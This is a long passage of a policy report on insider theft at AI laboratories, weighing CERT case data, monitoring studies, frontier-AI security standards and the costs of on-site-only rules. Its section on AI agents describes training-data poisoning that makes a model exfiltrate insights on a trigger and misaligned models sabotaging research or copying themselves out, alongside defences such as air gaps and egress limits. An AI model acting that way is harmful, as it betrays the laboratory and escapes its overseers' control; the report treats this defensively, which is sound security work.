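If an on-site-only rule had blocked remote access at all these organisations, and nobody had switched to stealing at work, it would have prevented the seven remote-only thefts and perhaps some or all of the four mixed ones. That is between 18% and 29% of the 38 cases with a known location. The rule would not have prevented the other 27 thefts, which were carried out entirely on site.

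The team chose its 50 cases from a pool of 64 because these had probably left traces on a computer or network. That excluded some thefts of paper, which mostly happen on site, and would also have excluded an employee who photographed a screen at home. The study also lists remote network access as the way the data left in 14 cases but places only 11 cases outside the office, and it does not explain the difference.

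CERT had earlier worked with the US Secret Service, which investigates computer and financial crime, on four reports titled *Insider Threat Study*, which cover incidents between 1996 and 2002. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) studied banks and other financial firms; Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) studied sabotage in any industry; Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) studied information technology and telecommunications companies; and the US Secret Service and CERT studied government agencies. CERT's later *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) looks at insiders who used programming to carry out an attack.

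| Study | Main type of case | Incidents | At least partly on site | At least partly remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Secret Service and CERT | Fraud at government agencies | 36 | 82% | 18% |
| Hanley and colleagues | Theft of intellectual property | 50 (location known in 38) | 82% | 29% |
| Randazzo and colleagues | Fraud at financial firms | 23 | 83% | 30% |
| Collins and colleagues | Sabotage and fraud by programming | 49 (location known in 38) | 58% | 45% |
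| Kowalski and colleagues | Sabotage and theft at technology companies | 52 | 57% | 49% |
| Keeney and colleagues | Sabotage | 49 | 43% | 64% |

Adding these rows together would count some incidents more than once. The four Secret Service reports cover 160 incidents, but the researchers had found only 149 cases in all, so some incidents appear in more than one report.

Sabotage has the highest share of remote cases. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the sabotage cases, and 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, often because it had fired them. They could no longer enter the building, but some could still log in, and deleting a database takes only a few commands. A spy, by contrast, usually wants to keep their job and leave everything looking normal. The theft study is therefore a better guide for an AI laboratory than the sabotage study, although it has only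 38 usable cases.

Later CERT work does not update the location figures. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in another *Spotlight On* report, examined 29 thefts of intellectual property for the benefit of a foreign government or organisation, which makes this the CERT study closest to espionage. The report does not give the number of thefts that took place on site, but of the 20 cases where the time is known, 14 happened only during working hours. Some insiders copied files from company servers in the office and some did so over a VPN. One took more than 20 boxes of research material out of a supposedly secure environment.

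By 2021 CERT's collection had grown to more than 3,000 incidents. The summary charts in *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) show how information left but not where the insider was. Email accounts for 141 incidents, removable media for 90, paper for 80, the web for 61 and speech for 42. The figure for speech is probably the least complete, because a conversation leaves less evidence than an email.

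### From shares to rates

An on-site share of 62% and a remote share of 22% might suggest that offices are nearly three times as dangerous. To compare the risks properly, we need to divide the thefts in each setting by the amount of work done there:

relative risk of remote work = (remote thefts ÷ on-site thefts) ÷ (remote work ÷ on-site work)

If 10% of the work was remote, this gives:

(22 ÷ 62) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 3.2

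Remote access would then be over-represented among the thefts by a factor of 3.2. Nobody recorded how much of the work at these organisations was remote, so the percentages in the first column below are assumptions. The last two columns show how much the 12 cases with no known location could change the result.

| Assumed share of work done remotely | Relative risk from the known cases | If all 12 unknown cases were on site | If all 12 unknown cases were remote |
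|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The same 50 cases can therefore make remote work look several times as risky as office work, or only half as risky. The upper rows are probably nearer the truth, because working from home was much less common when these thefts took place. Kowalski and colleagues report that 86% of the 37 technology companies for which they had data allowed some remote access, but a company that lets its engineers log in from home in an emergency may still do nearly all its work in the office.

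The record gives some indication that remote access was riskier than on-site work, but much of the difference could come from people who were not remote workers.

Some were former employees. In the study of technology companies, 88% of the insiders who attacked remotely had already left. About 30 of the study's 57 insiders still worked for the company they attacked, and by these figures only about three of the 30 can have used remote access. If a tenth of the work at these companies was remote, a current employee was about as likely to attack in an hour at home as in an hour at the office:

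(3 ÷ 27) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 1.0

This is a rough reconstruction from rounded percentages, and many of the incidents were sabotage. Still, it shows that remote work can look much less dangerous when the count excludes former staff.

A ban on remote access would still have kept most of those former employees out. Closing their accounts on the day they left would have been far cheaper, and in 23% of the cases the employer had failed to do so. But in another 29%, the employer had disabled the insider's access before the attack, and the insider got in anyway. Some insiders used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created. Removing the remote-access gateway protects a company against password leaks it doesn't know about, which no procedure for departing employees can do.

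Other remote thieves were probably office workers who logged in at night. Hanley and colleagues found that 36% of the thefts by remote network access happened after normal working hours, and the time was unknown in another 29%. An engineer who works at headquarters all day but downloads files from home at midnight counts as a remote case. Many of these thefts happened just before the insider resigned or soon after they accepted a job with a competitor. CERT's research suggests that most insiders who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days of leaving. A laboratory could therefore cut off remote access for anyone who has given notice, with little disruption to everyone else, but this would not stop people who steal before they announce their departure.

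Differences in detection also distort the record. Remote connections create logs. In the sabotage study, system logs helped to identify the insider in 70% of cases, and 73% of those cases involved remote access logs. Someone who attacks over a VPN may be easier to catch than someone who uses a colleague's unlocked computer, which would make remote attacks look more common than they are. Photographing a screen leaves little evidence, so it is probably more common than the record suggests. Most incidents never reach any public record. In a 2010 survey cited by Hanley and colleagues, organisations said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or the police.

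A laboratory could not work out how many thefts it could prevent even from a correct rate, because thieves can choose where to act. One insider told Randazzo and colleagues that home was the easier place to act, since nobody there was likely to watch what he was doing, which supports the idea that colleagues deter theft. Yet of the roughly seven incidents at financial firms that involved access from home, four also involved actions at the workplace. Some of those four insiders might have done everything at work if they had lost their remote access.

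The same researchers recommended limiting remote access to email and less important data, much as a laboratory could do with its own gateway.

### Can monitoring software recognise a thief at home?

MITRE has made the most direct comparison of on-site and remote workers. In 2018, 150 employees on company premises searched for and collected sensitive information on a live corporate network. In 2021, 150 employees who were working remotely because of the pandemic did the same task. Some participants acted as malicious insiders, while others did the task as part of their ordinary work.

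The researchers combined 8,626 different computer activities from the two studies and looked for those that separated the malicious participants from the others. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that the malicious participants used different strategies from the others to search for and collect information, and that most of the warning signs held both on site and remotely. An employer that already monitors its office staff can therefore use most of the same warning signs when they work remotely.

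MITRE did not assign people to the two groups at random. The groups took part three years apart, the later one during a pandemic, so their software, habits and stress levels may have differed as well as their locations. If MITRE had found a large gap between the groups, nobody could say which difference had caused it. These differences matter less for a finding of similarity, because a warning sign that still works after so many changes is probably reliable, unless two of the changes cancelled each other out.

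The experiment tested whether software can recognise malicious behaviour. It did not measure how often people steal, because the researchers assigned some participants to behave maliciously. It also did not compare how on-site and remote workers remove data. According to MITRE (2022), the remote workers in the 2021 study collected data and took it out of the network, but the on-site group in 2018 only collected it. The comparison therefore leaves out removal, the step at which a private room and a phone would help an insider most.

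Most of the warning signs also came from software on the device the employee used, not from network traffic. MITRE's result therefore supports remote work on managed devices, where the employer can install such software, but not on personal laptops.

Interviews and questionnaires identified 24 ways in which employees removed data and 76 ways in which they avoided discovery. Many of these methods broke no rule. Many of the removal methods appeared in computer logs but looked much like normal work, so MITRE advises employers to focus on risky behaviour before the data leaves. It also advises them not to treat out-of-hours work as a warning sign unless it is extreme. Hanley and colleagues had recommended checking for after-hours access, but at that time an employee who logged in at ten at night stood out more.

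MITRE ran the 2021 study jointly with DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software and benefits if employers believe such software works on remote staff. The public summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either setting, so monitoring could be equally good or equally poor in both. An employer would need to know which before relying on it to protect model weights.

### Are remote workers more careless?

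A survey of American workers, described by its researchers in The Conversation, suggests that people who work from home may be more careful about security than people who work in offices. The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to question 203 people who had recently moved to full-time remote work and 147 who worked in an office. On average, the remote workers were more aware of security threats and more likely to take precautions, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender, industry, company size, job position and time spent working remotely.

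The researchers suspect that office workers become complacent because they expect their employer to protect them, while remote workers realise they must look after themselves. That is plausible, but the survey relied on people's reports of their own behaviour and did not measure whether remote workers clicked on fewer deceptive emails or lost fewer laptops. It included no hybrid workers, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra caution of people new to remote work might fade.

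Other self-reports suggest the opposite. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a scholarly article, repeats a figure that 62% of employees follow security procedures less closely when they are away from the office. Both results could be true, because an employee may take fewer precautions at home than they did at work and still take more than the average employee who always worked on-site.

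Neither result is much evidence about deliberate theft. A researcher who plans to sell a training method may use strong passwords and never fall for a phishing email. If remote workers are more careful, that reduces the risk from carelessness and from outsiders who hijack accounts, but not from other threats.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses the pandemic to test whether remote work increases insider theft. In March 2020 the pandemic sent huge numbers of office workers home at almost the same time, whatever their employers thought about the security risks. A researcher could compare confirmed thefts before and after the change in teams that went home and in similar teams that had to stay on site. This could provide evidence that older case records lack, because if thefts rose more among the people who went home, location would be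 a likely cause.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from interviews with security professionals in the US government and private companies. *Managing Insider Threats in a Remote Work Environment* (2021), published by INSA, an American association for the intelligence and national security community, reports that some organisations saw employees hoarding data early in the pandemic. People who feared for their jobs tried to take files that might help them find or do another one. The hoarding declined as staff kept their positions and were reminded of the rules. Job insecurity explains this pattern better than remote work does, because hoarding caused mainly by working from home should have continued for as long as people stayed at home.

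The interviewees disagreed about how much protection they had lost. Several companies saw no decline in how well their insider threat programmes worked, and one manager said online interviews were easier to arrange, so investigators could complete more of them. INSA cautions that such interviews may have revealed less than in-person ones. Managers and colleagues also found it harder to notice changes in behaviour. When remote employees left, companies struggled to recover their laptops and secure the data on them.

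The suddenness of the move to remote work in 2020 caused some of the problems. Security staff had to set up new systems, which left them less time to look for threats. Monitoring software used people's normal behaviour in the office as its baseline, and one interviewee described a surge of false alarms until the organisation adjusted it. A company that has offered remote work for years would not face this disruption, so the experience of that year probably overstates the risks of remote work in that respect.

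These are recollections, and INSA gives no count of thefts before or after the change. Many of its interviewees were also describing the performance of programmes they ran.

Company surveys show increases in insider incidents during these years, but they can't separate the effect of work location from other causes. ASIS International's *Infographic* reports results from a study that the research firm Ponemon Institute conducted and the security company Proofpoint sponsored. In 2022, 67% of companies had more than 20 insider incidents a year, up from 53% in 2018. Negligence caused 56% of the incidents and malicious insiders 26%, so the total could rise without an increase in theft.

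Such figures also varied widely when people were still in the office. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) gives survey results from 2004 to 2018, in which the share of organisations reporting at least one insider incident ranged from 34% to 55%. Ponemon's measure is different, but this range suggests that a change of 14 percentage points between two surveys is not strong evidence of anything unusual.

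Another series, from the consultancy Kroll, begins in 2022, when many employees had already been working remotely for two years, so it cannot show whether insider cases increased when remote work began. Insiders accounted for 31% of Kroll's unauthorised-access cases in the first quarter of that year, 24% in the second and nearly 35% in the third, according to Security Magazine's *Insider threat peaks to highest level in Q3 2022*. The article links the higher risk to the large number of people changing jobs as well as to remote work, and CERT's findings about departing employees make job changes a credible cause. The insider share can also rise because outsiders carry out fewer attacks.

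The *2022 Insider Risk Report* from the vendor DTEX Systems states that 75% of the investigations that led to criminal prosecutions involved activity from home. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* cites this figure as evidence that remote work made insider threats substantially worse. But if people at DTEX's customers did 75% of their work from home in 2021, we would expect the same figure even if location made no difference. If they did half their work from home, the rate of such cases for a given amount of work would be three times as high at home as on site. DTEX's summary gives neither the share of work done at home nor the number of prosecutions.

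DTEX also reports that incidents requiring action rose 72% between 2020 and 2021. Remote work was already widespread for most of 2020, so this compares one pandemic year with another. The company counts incidents among its own customers, and the total may have grown because it gained customers or because its software detected more. Vendors see investigations that never become public, and their descriptions of how people steal can be useful. But their percentages are weak evidence without the number of employees they cover, particularly when the vendor sells a remedy for the problem.

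Espionage cases are too rare to reveal a modest change. If prosecutors bring an average of five a year, chance alone would often move the annual total between three and seven, so a 50% increase could easily go unnoticed. Cases can also take years to surface. And because the most secret material mostly stayed in secure rooms throughout the pandemic, spies had little remote access to exploit.

A single laboratory could not answer the question with its own data either. Suppose one on-site employee in 2,000 steals something important each year, and remote work doubles that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 25 thefts by on-site workers and 50 by remote workers. That would require observing roughly 50,000 employees in each group for a year and discovering every theft. A laboratory with 5,000 employees, half of them remote,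 would need 20 years.

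## What do security standards for frontier AI require about where people work?

Case records are not enough to determine how much location matters, so the people who write security plans for AI laboratories rely largely on expert judgement. Three documents set out that judgement in detail: RAND's 2024 report on model weights, the 2026 report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues. The report on algorithmic insights has the clearest rule on location. It requires staff to work at particular premises only when a laboratory has to defend itself against leading state agencies, and even then the premises can be far from the data centre.

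None of the three documents is binding. RAND offers its levels for information and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a laboratory would probably need if it chose to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and was published with a request for corrections.

The three documents also overlap. The two RAND reports share two authors and a method, and the SL5 draft takes its target from the first RAND report. At least three security specialists, from Anthropic, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, contributed to both the 2024 report and the SL5 draft. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

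### Weights: where the servers are

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most of the measures the report lists for protecting model weights control where the weights are and who can copy them, so they apply wherever an engineer works.

At SL1, the weights are mainly in cloud providers' guarded data centres, and the laboratory trusts its employees to keep sensitive data on company systems. SL2 confines the weights to servers. It also lists "stringent remote work policies", so remote work is already a concern when the attacker is a lone professional hacker. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, so these policies must be meant to keep outsiders away from employees' devices and connections.

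Defences against insiders begin at SL3. The main ones are giving fewer people access, requiring more than one person's approval, and letting users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. An engineer can then run or adjust a model without handling the file that contains it. SL3 also has staff search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices.

SL4 requires isolating the stored weights, limiting in hardware how fast data can leave, and banning devices near the equipment. SL5 requires an air gap around the weights, which prevents remote access from home. It also requires supervision of everyone who enters and protection matching what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence.

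RAND makes one exception to this isolation, for models in production use, because customers reach them over the internet and the laboratory cannot cut them off completely. The report recommends developing hardware that would let a model answer requests without exposing its weights. Until such hardware exists, an attacker might break into the customer-facing service and steal the same weights that researchers can reach only from a guarded building.

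### Insights: where the people are

A laboratory can lock weights in a server, but not a training method that twenty researchers need to discuss, so the levels for insights cover people's daily work in much more detail than the levels for weights. Each level for insights includes the measures of the levels below it and the matching protections for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where staff may work on insights | Rule on devices |
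|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No fixed place | Basic protection on key computers |
| ISL2 | Lone professional hackers | No fixed place | Central management of phones and laptops |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No fixed place | Company devices only, no removable drives |
| ISL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Approved fixed offices | No outside devices in secure areas |
| ISL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | Secured company premises | As ISL4, on isolated networks |

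ISL3 allows remote access but restricts the equipment. It bars personally owned computers from the systems that hold insights, even if they could connect through a remote desktop. On company devices and in remote sessions, it limits screenshots, printing and copying to other programs. The software that grants access can also take location into account, so a laboratory could refuse a login from a hotel but still let staff work at home.

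At ISL4, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, staff may connect only from a small set of "approved, static office locations". Each office must meet standards for physical security, network connections and monitoring. Staff can't connect while travelling or from a shared desk in a coworking space. The rule doesn't mention private homes, but few homes could meet those standards, and few employees would want their employer to monitor their home. The report calls this remote work, but if the laboratory runs the offices, it amounts to an on-site-only rule.

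ISL4 also requires the phone ban and exit searches used in secure rooms, and no one may have access to the most sensitive insights alone. Outside work, employees must get approval for international travel and disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them.

ISL5 forbids remote work, including over a VPN, on any task that gives access to insights or to the systems that administer them. The report allows no exceptions, even during an outage, so an engineer whose system fails at night has to come in. Staff may not discuss insights outside approved areas, even in private conversation.

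The ISL5 list also includes on-site living quarters. Staff "might be required" to live at or next to the facility, which would reduce their contact with outsiders and let the laboratory monitor them more continuously. This is one of the few measures in the three documents that address an obvious weakness of secure rooms, which is that people leave them to go home. The report combines it with limits on travel. Los Alamos had both, and Fuchs and Hall still met their couriers, so even this intrusive measure would probably only slow a determined insider.

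### Why the rule starts at ISL4

The first rule in this series that confines people to particular premises defends against OC4, the standard operations of a leading state agency. This is probably because such agencies are equipped to carry out the attacks that a controlled office prevents best, such as getting into a hotel room, tampering with a laptop, or watching a researcher's house for weeks. A lone hacker has little reason to travel to someone's home when a deceptive email may work.

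The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software components. These attacks exploit mistakes that employees can also make in an office. A laboratory that hasn't fixed them would gain little from requiring staff to work on site.

The reasoning is less convincing for insiders, whom ISL3 is supposed to stop. ISL3 would not stop an employee at home from photographing the screen, as engineers at TSMC allegedly did, though it would limit the damage. It divides research into compartments, so each employee sees less, and it adds watermarks and software that monitors for unusual behaviour. But the ban on phones and the rule on location come only at ISL4.

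The effort and disruption involved probably explain the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an organisation can achieve ISL3 within a recognisable corporate structure, whereas ISL4 is likely to reshape how it operates. When they sorted the experts' comments by theme, they listed eliminating remote work as an example of a measure that takes a great deal of effort.

A laboratory doesn't have to adopt a whole level at once. The report calls for organisations to set priorities that fit their circumstances, and allows them to choose, for example, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A laboratory mainly worried about an employee with a phone could therefore set up a phone-free room for two or three projects and leave everyone else at ISL3.

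### How much weight the experts' view deserves

The levels for insights are based on the judgement of a small group. Twenty specialists took part in a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, of whom ten attended in person and ten completed the written exercises separately. The team also held eight interviews of about 45 minutes each, reviewed the literature, and asked participants and members of an industry forum to comment on the draft.

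Participants answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could carry out each type of attack and whether a defence would work. The team combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared the attackers' score with the defenders' score and used the difference to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

With so few people, two or three changed votes could noticeably move a score. The group was also mostly security specialists. Four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The people who would have to work under a location rule therefore had little say. Each level also combines several measures, so a judgement that ISL4 would stop a state agency doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the fixed offices.

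Most intelligence veterans wanted shielded rooms and soundproofing, but some cybersecurity specialists were doubtful. Each group's experience could mislead it. Intelligence officers have seen attacks that most companies never face, while a company's security team may have missed such an attack because it succeeded.

Measures that interfere with productivity and collaboration were also very controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it had serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks for a particular organisation. That depends on how valuable the organisation's secrets are and who wants them, which a security specialist may be no better placed to judge than the laboratory's own managers.

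In the 2024 interviews, RAND's experts similarly largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, moving everyone on site would not protect the weights from such an attack. Some experts also wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

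### An approved site, which need not be the data centre

Of the three documents, the SL5 draft is the most specific about buildings, because it concentrates on things that take years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind it, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, whose models states would have a very strong motive to steal.

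Thiergart and colleagues would put the most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. Any computer that can reach protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened room that follows the relevant parts of the US government's rules for SCIFs. Two authorised people must always be present. Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort. The room has no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment, and no windows unless safety codes require them.

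But a Red Zone can be far from the computers it connects to. The draft gives the example of a remote office in San Francisco that could join the network over an encrypted link. Traffic would pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers at each end of the link, so that a flaw in one product would not expose it. The air gap separates the whole private network, which can extend across several cities, from the outside world.

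This works because a secure room's protections do not depend on its distance from the servers. Moving researchers to the data centre could increase the risk that someone removes disks, because more people would work near the disks.

The draft keeps most people away from the weights, which are stored in "Weight Enclaves", separate parts of the network that each occupy a single facility. Nobody can write and run code interactively in an enclave. Researchers have to submit code, which runs only after it has been tested and digitally signed. Results leave through hardware that limits outgoing data. Enclaves cannot connect directly to each other, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Under these rules, a researcher in San Francisco could use a model in another state without ever entering the building that holds its weights.

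Still, every extra office adds a building to inspect, a team to vet and a link that can be attacked. Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about long-distance links between enclaves apply equally to the link with an office, which would carry insights small enough to pass under an egress limit. If nobody can secure such links against the most capable states, the case for bringing researchers to a single guarded campus becomes much stronger.

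Under the draft, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the approved rooms. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

### AI agents are already inside

Rules about where people work do not constrain AI agents that run on a laboratory's servers. Such an agent is in effect always on site, and it may have access to more code than any single researcher.

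Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify two ways in which internal AI tools could leak insights. A coding assistant with broad access might show one team's secrets to an employee who isn't supposed to see them. An attacker could also plant material in a model's training data so that a particular trigger makes the model gather insights or send them out. Neither requires anyone to enter the building. The report's ISL4 rules ban outside AI coding assistants that send data to another company, but the ban doesn't cover the laboratory's own assistants.

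A laboratory that bans remote access can also restore it unintentionally through AI agents. It might require researchers to work in a secure room but let them send instructions to an internal agent from their phones in the evening. The agent can then open files and describe their contents. A location rule has to cover every tool that can reach the protected material, including chat interfaces.

The SL5 draft expects AI models to design and run research experiments inside the protected network. It treats misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct form of insider threat. This version contains no measures specific to that threat, although it says that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models. The air gap and the limit on outgoing data apply to AI agents as well as people. The draft also confines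 AI-run experiments to restricted environments outside the enclaves, because humans will not have fully reviewed some of their code.

Two-person integrity helps much less when AI agents do the research, because a colleague who would notice someone picking up a disk cannot follow what hundreds of agents are doing on a server. As agents do more of the work, more of the security has to come from limits on what software can reach and send, and the location of the remaining staff matters less for protecting model weights. Location may still matter for protecting research insights, because the people who direct the agents will need to understand the results.

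### What laboratories do now

Current practice appears to be well short of the strictest levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of its project, states that best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5 and that, on the present course, laboratories will probably not get there before AI can automate AI research. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to stress the shortfall, but its contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Those named in the acknowledgements do not necessarily endorse every part of the draft.

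The protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025, such as hardware keys and peer approval for access to weights, work the same way at home and in the office. The company told its San Francisco staff to work from home because of a possible guards' strike, so their work can't all have been restricted to the office, but they may not have been able to reach the most sensitive systems from home.

The OpenAI conference room where a recorder was hidden evidently fell short of ISL4, which would confine the most sensitive conversations to soundproofed, isolated rooms and ban outside electronics from secure areas. OpenAI may, however, protect its research areas more strictly than its executive meeting rooms.

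Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers may already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures and could probably begin work on ISL3 today. If so, most laboratories are still below the level where a location rule would start. They could order staff into approved offices immediately, but the shielded rooms and vetted teams needed to make those offices secure can take years to prepare. The report therefore advises any laboratory that expects to need ISL4 to start preparing the buildings and screening staff well before it imposes the rule.

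## Is the reduction in risk worth the lost productivity?

An on-site-only rule costs something every year, whereas a serious theft may never happen. A laboratory can compare the two with a break-even test. The rule is worth having if

p × s × e × L > C

- p is the chance of a serious theft in a year without the rule.
- s is the share of that risk on routes that physical presence can close, such as a hijacked home computer or a phone pointed at a screen in a spare room.
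- e is the fraction of that share that the rule removes, since some thieves will switch to another route.
- L is the loss if the theft happens.
- C is the yearly cost of the rule in lost work, departures, hiring and buildings.

Nobody knows most of these numbers for an AI laboratory. Even so, the test gives a rough idea of how damaging a theft would have to be to justify the rule.

### A worked example

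Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each produce work worth $2 million a year, and the rule makes them 5% less productive. Suppose also that p is 5%, s is 30% and e is 50%. All these inputs are illustrative.

C = 1,000 × $2 million × 5% = $100 million a year

Reduction in risk = 5% × 30% × 50% = 0.75 percentage points

Break-even loss = $100 million ÷ 0.0075 = about $13.3 billion

The rule lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4.25%. It is worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than $13.3 billion, which is over six years' work by the entire research staff.

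Suppose the rule covers only the 50 people with access to model weights. C falls to $5 million. A lower s of 15% is reasonable, because egress limits already remove some of the risk that physical presence would otherwise reduce. The risk then falls by 0.375 percentage points, and the break-even loss is about $1.3 billion, or eight months' work by the research staff.

By these figures, the narrower rule gives half the reduction in risk for a twentieth of the lost productivity. But it does not protect the insights that the other 950 researchers know, and the example assumes that a theft of weights alone is as likely as the thefts in the first calculation.

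### Which inputs change the answer

The table changes one input at a time in the example with 1,000 researchers.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft (p) | 5% | 1% to 20% | $67 billion down to $3.3 billion |
| Share on routes presence can close (s) | 30% | 10% to 60% | $40 billion down to $6.7 billion |
| Fraction the rule removes (e) | 50% | 20% to 80% | $33 billion down to $8.3 billion |
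| Productivity loss | 5% | 1% to 17% | $2.7 billion up to $45 billion |

The break-even loss is about $200 million if all four inputs are at the end of their ranges that favours the rule, and $1.7 trillion if all four are at the other end. With a range this wide, someone who already has a strong opinion about the rule can easily find inputs to support it.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, addresses the chance of theft. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American company have access to its most useful secrets, and that 0.5% of them, or five people, are leaking to a rival state. That is roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. Security professionals Dean polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Even a 50% chance over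 five years is about 13% a year, well above the 5% in the example.

A higher p does not necessarily strengthen the case for the rule if the laboratory has several spies. When p is high, the rule may reduce the number of secrets that leak, but it hardly changes the chance that the rival gets at least one. Suppose that each of Dean's five people has a 60% chance of getting an important insight out in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If the rule reduces each person's chance by 15%, as in the example, from 60% to 51%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 97%.

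The evidence for s is old and covers only insiders. In CERT's records, a ban on remote access could have blocked between 18% and 29% of the thefts with a known location. No one has measured e. A value of 50% might suit a secure room but is high for an ordinary office.

The loss is perhaps the hardest input to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that leaked insights could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. The cost of training a stolen model is a poor measure of the loss, because the laboratory keeps its own copy but loses its advantage over whoever now has the other one. In Dean's scenario, American companies lead Chinese ones by about six months. Six months' work by the example's researchers is worth $1 billion, which is slightly less than the break-even loss for the narrower rule and far less than that for the general one. Including computing costs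 and lost sales could multiply that amount several times.

People outside the laboratory would also suffer some of the harm. If a theft had a 1% chance of leading to an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, that alone would add $10 billion to L, and the laboratory would bear little of it. A government could therefore reasonably demand a rule that the laboratory would reject if it counted only its own losses.

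### Offices and secure rooms

Most research on productivity compares working from home with working in an ordinary office. Working in an isolated secure room probably reduces productivity much more than working in an ordinary office does.

The best evidence on offices is a randomised trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, assigned 1,612 engineers and other graduate staff to two groups by whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date. For six months, one group could work from home two days a week and the other came in every day. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in the amount of code that the 653 computer engineers wrote. Before the trial, managers expected home working to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average,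 but afterwards they thought it had a slightly positive effect. No one in the trial worked entirely from home, so the results may not apply to a laboratory with many fully remote staff.

Sitting near colleagues can improve the quality of work but reduce output. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, some on teams that shared a building and some on teams spread over several sites. They compared how the teams changed when the offices closed in 2020 and estimated that sitting near teammates increased the comments engineers received on their code by 18.3%. After the company asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers on teams that shared a building introduced fewer bugs than those on scattered teams but wrote 11.7% fewer programs a month. Experienced engineers accounted for the drop,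 apparently because they spent more time helping others. Quality improved most among newer and younger staff.

The balance for a laboratory therefore depends partly on who its researchers are. Recent graduates might benefit from working in the office, while senior specialists might produce less now but have better-trained colleagues later. Requiring office work could plausibly lower productivity by 5%, leave it unchanged, or even raise it slightly. If it does raise productivity, a laboratory can set attendance days for that reason and still allow remote access.

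If a secure room is air-gapped, someone has to check and bring in every software library and dataset that researchers need. Research on this burden is scarce. Woepse and Wong (2018) argued in *Software development challenges with air-gap isolation* that earlier work on the costs of security had often overlooked the productivity of software developers. They surveyed staff at Analytical Graphics, a company whose developers dealt with air gaps every day. Their survey predates AI coding tools, which have increased the productivity most companies lose through isolation. A frontier laboratory can avoid much of this added loss by running its own models inside the air gap.

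Booz Allen's *Multi-Class Operations to Power Intelligence Missions* gives one of the few figures for classified sites. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, reports that developers' productivity rose by 20% when it moved suitable tasks to remote work. Reversing that change would reduce output by about 17%, the upper figure in the table. This is weak evidence, because Booz Allen was promoting its own services and had picked the developers whose work was easiest to separate from classified material. If the 17% reduction did apply to the 50 people with access to weights, their break-even loss would rise from $1.3 billion to $4.5 billion.

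Splitting a team between a secure room and an ordinary office could be worse than putting everyone in one place. Emanuel and colleagues found that working in buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. When a team gained one distant member, feedback also fell sharply between colleagues who still sat together, probably because their meetings had moved online. Someone in a secure room may not even be able to join a video call. A laboratory that isolates a project should probably isolate the whole team.

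The strictest arrangements also limit who can work together. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They call this particularly difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. A researcher who would have noticed that one team's method solved another team's problem may never hear about either.

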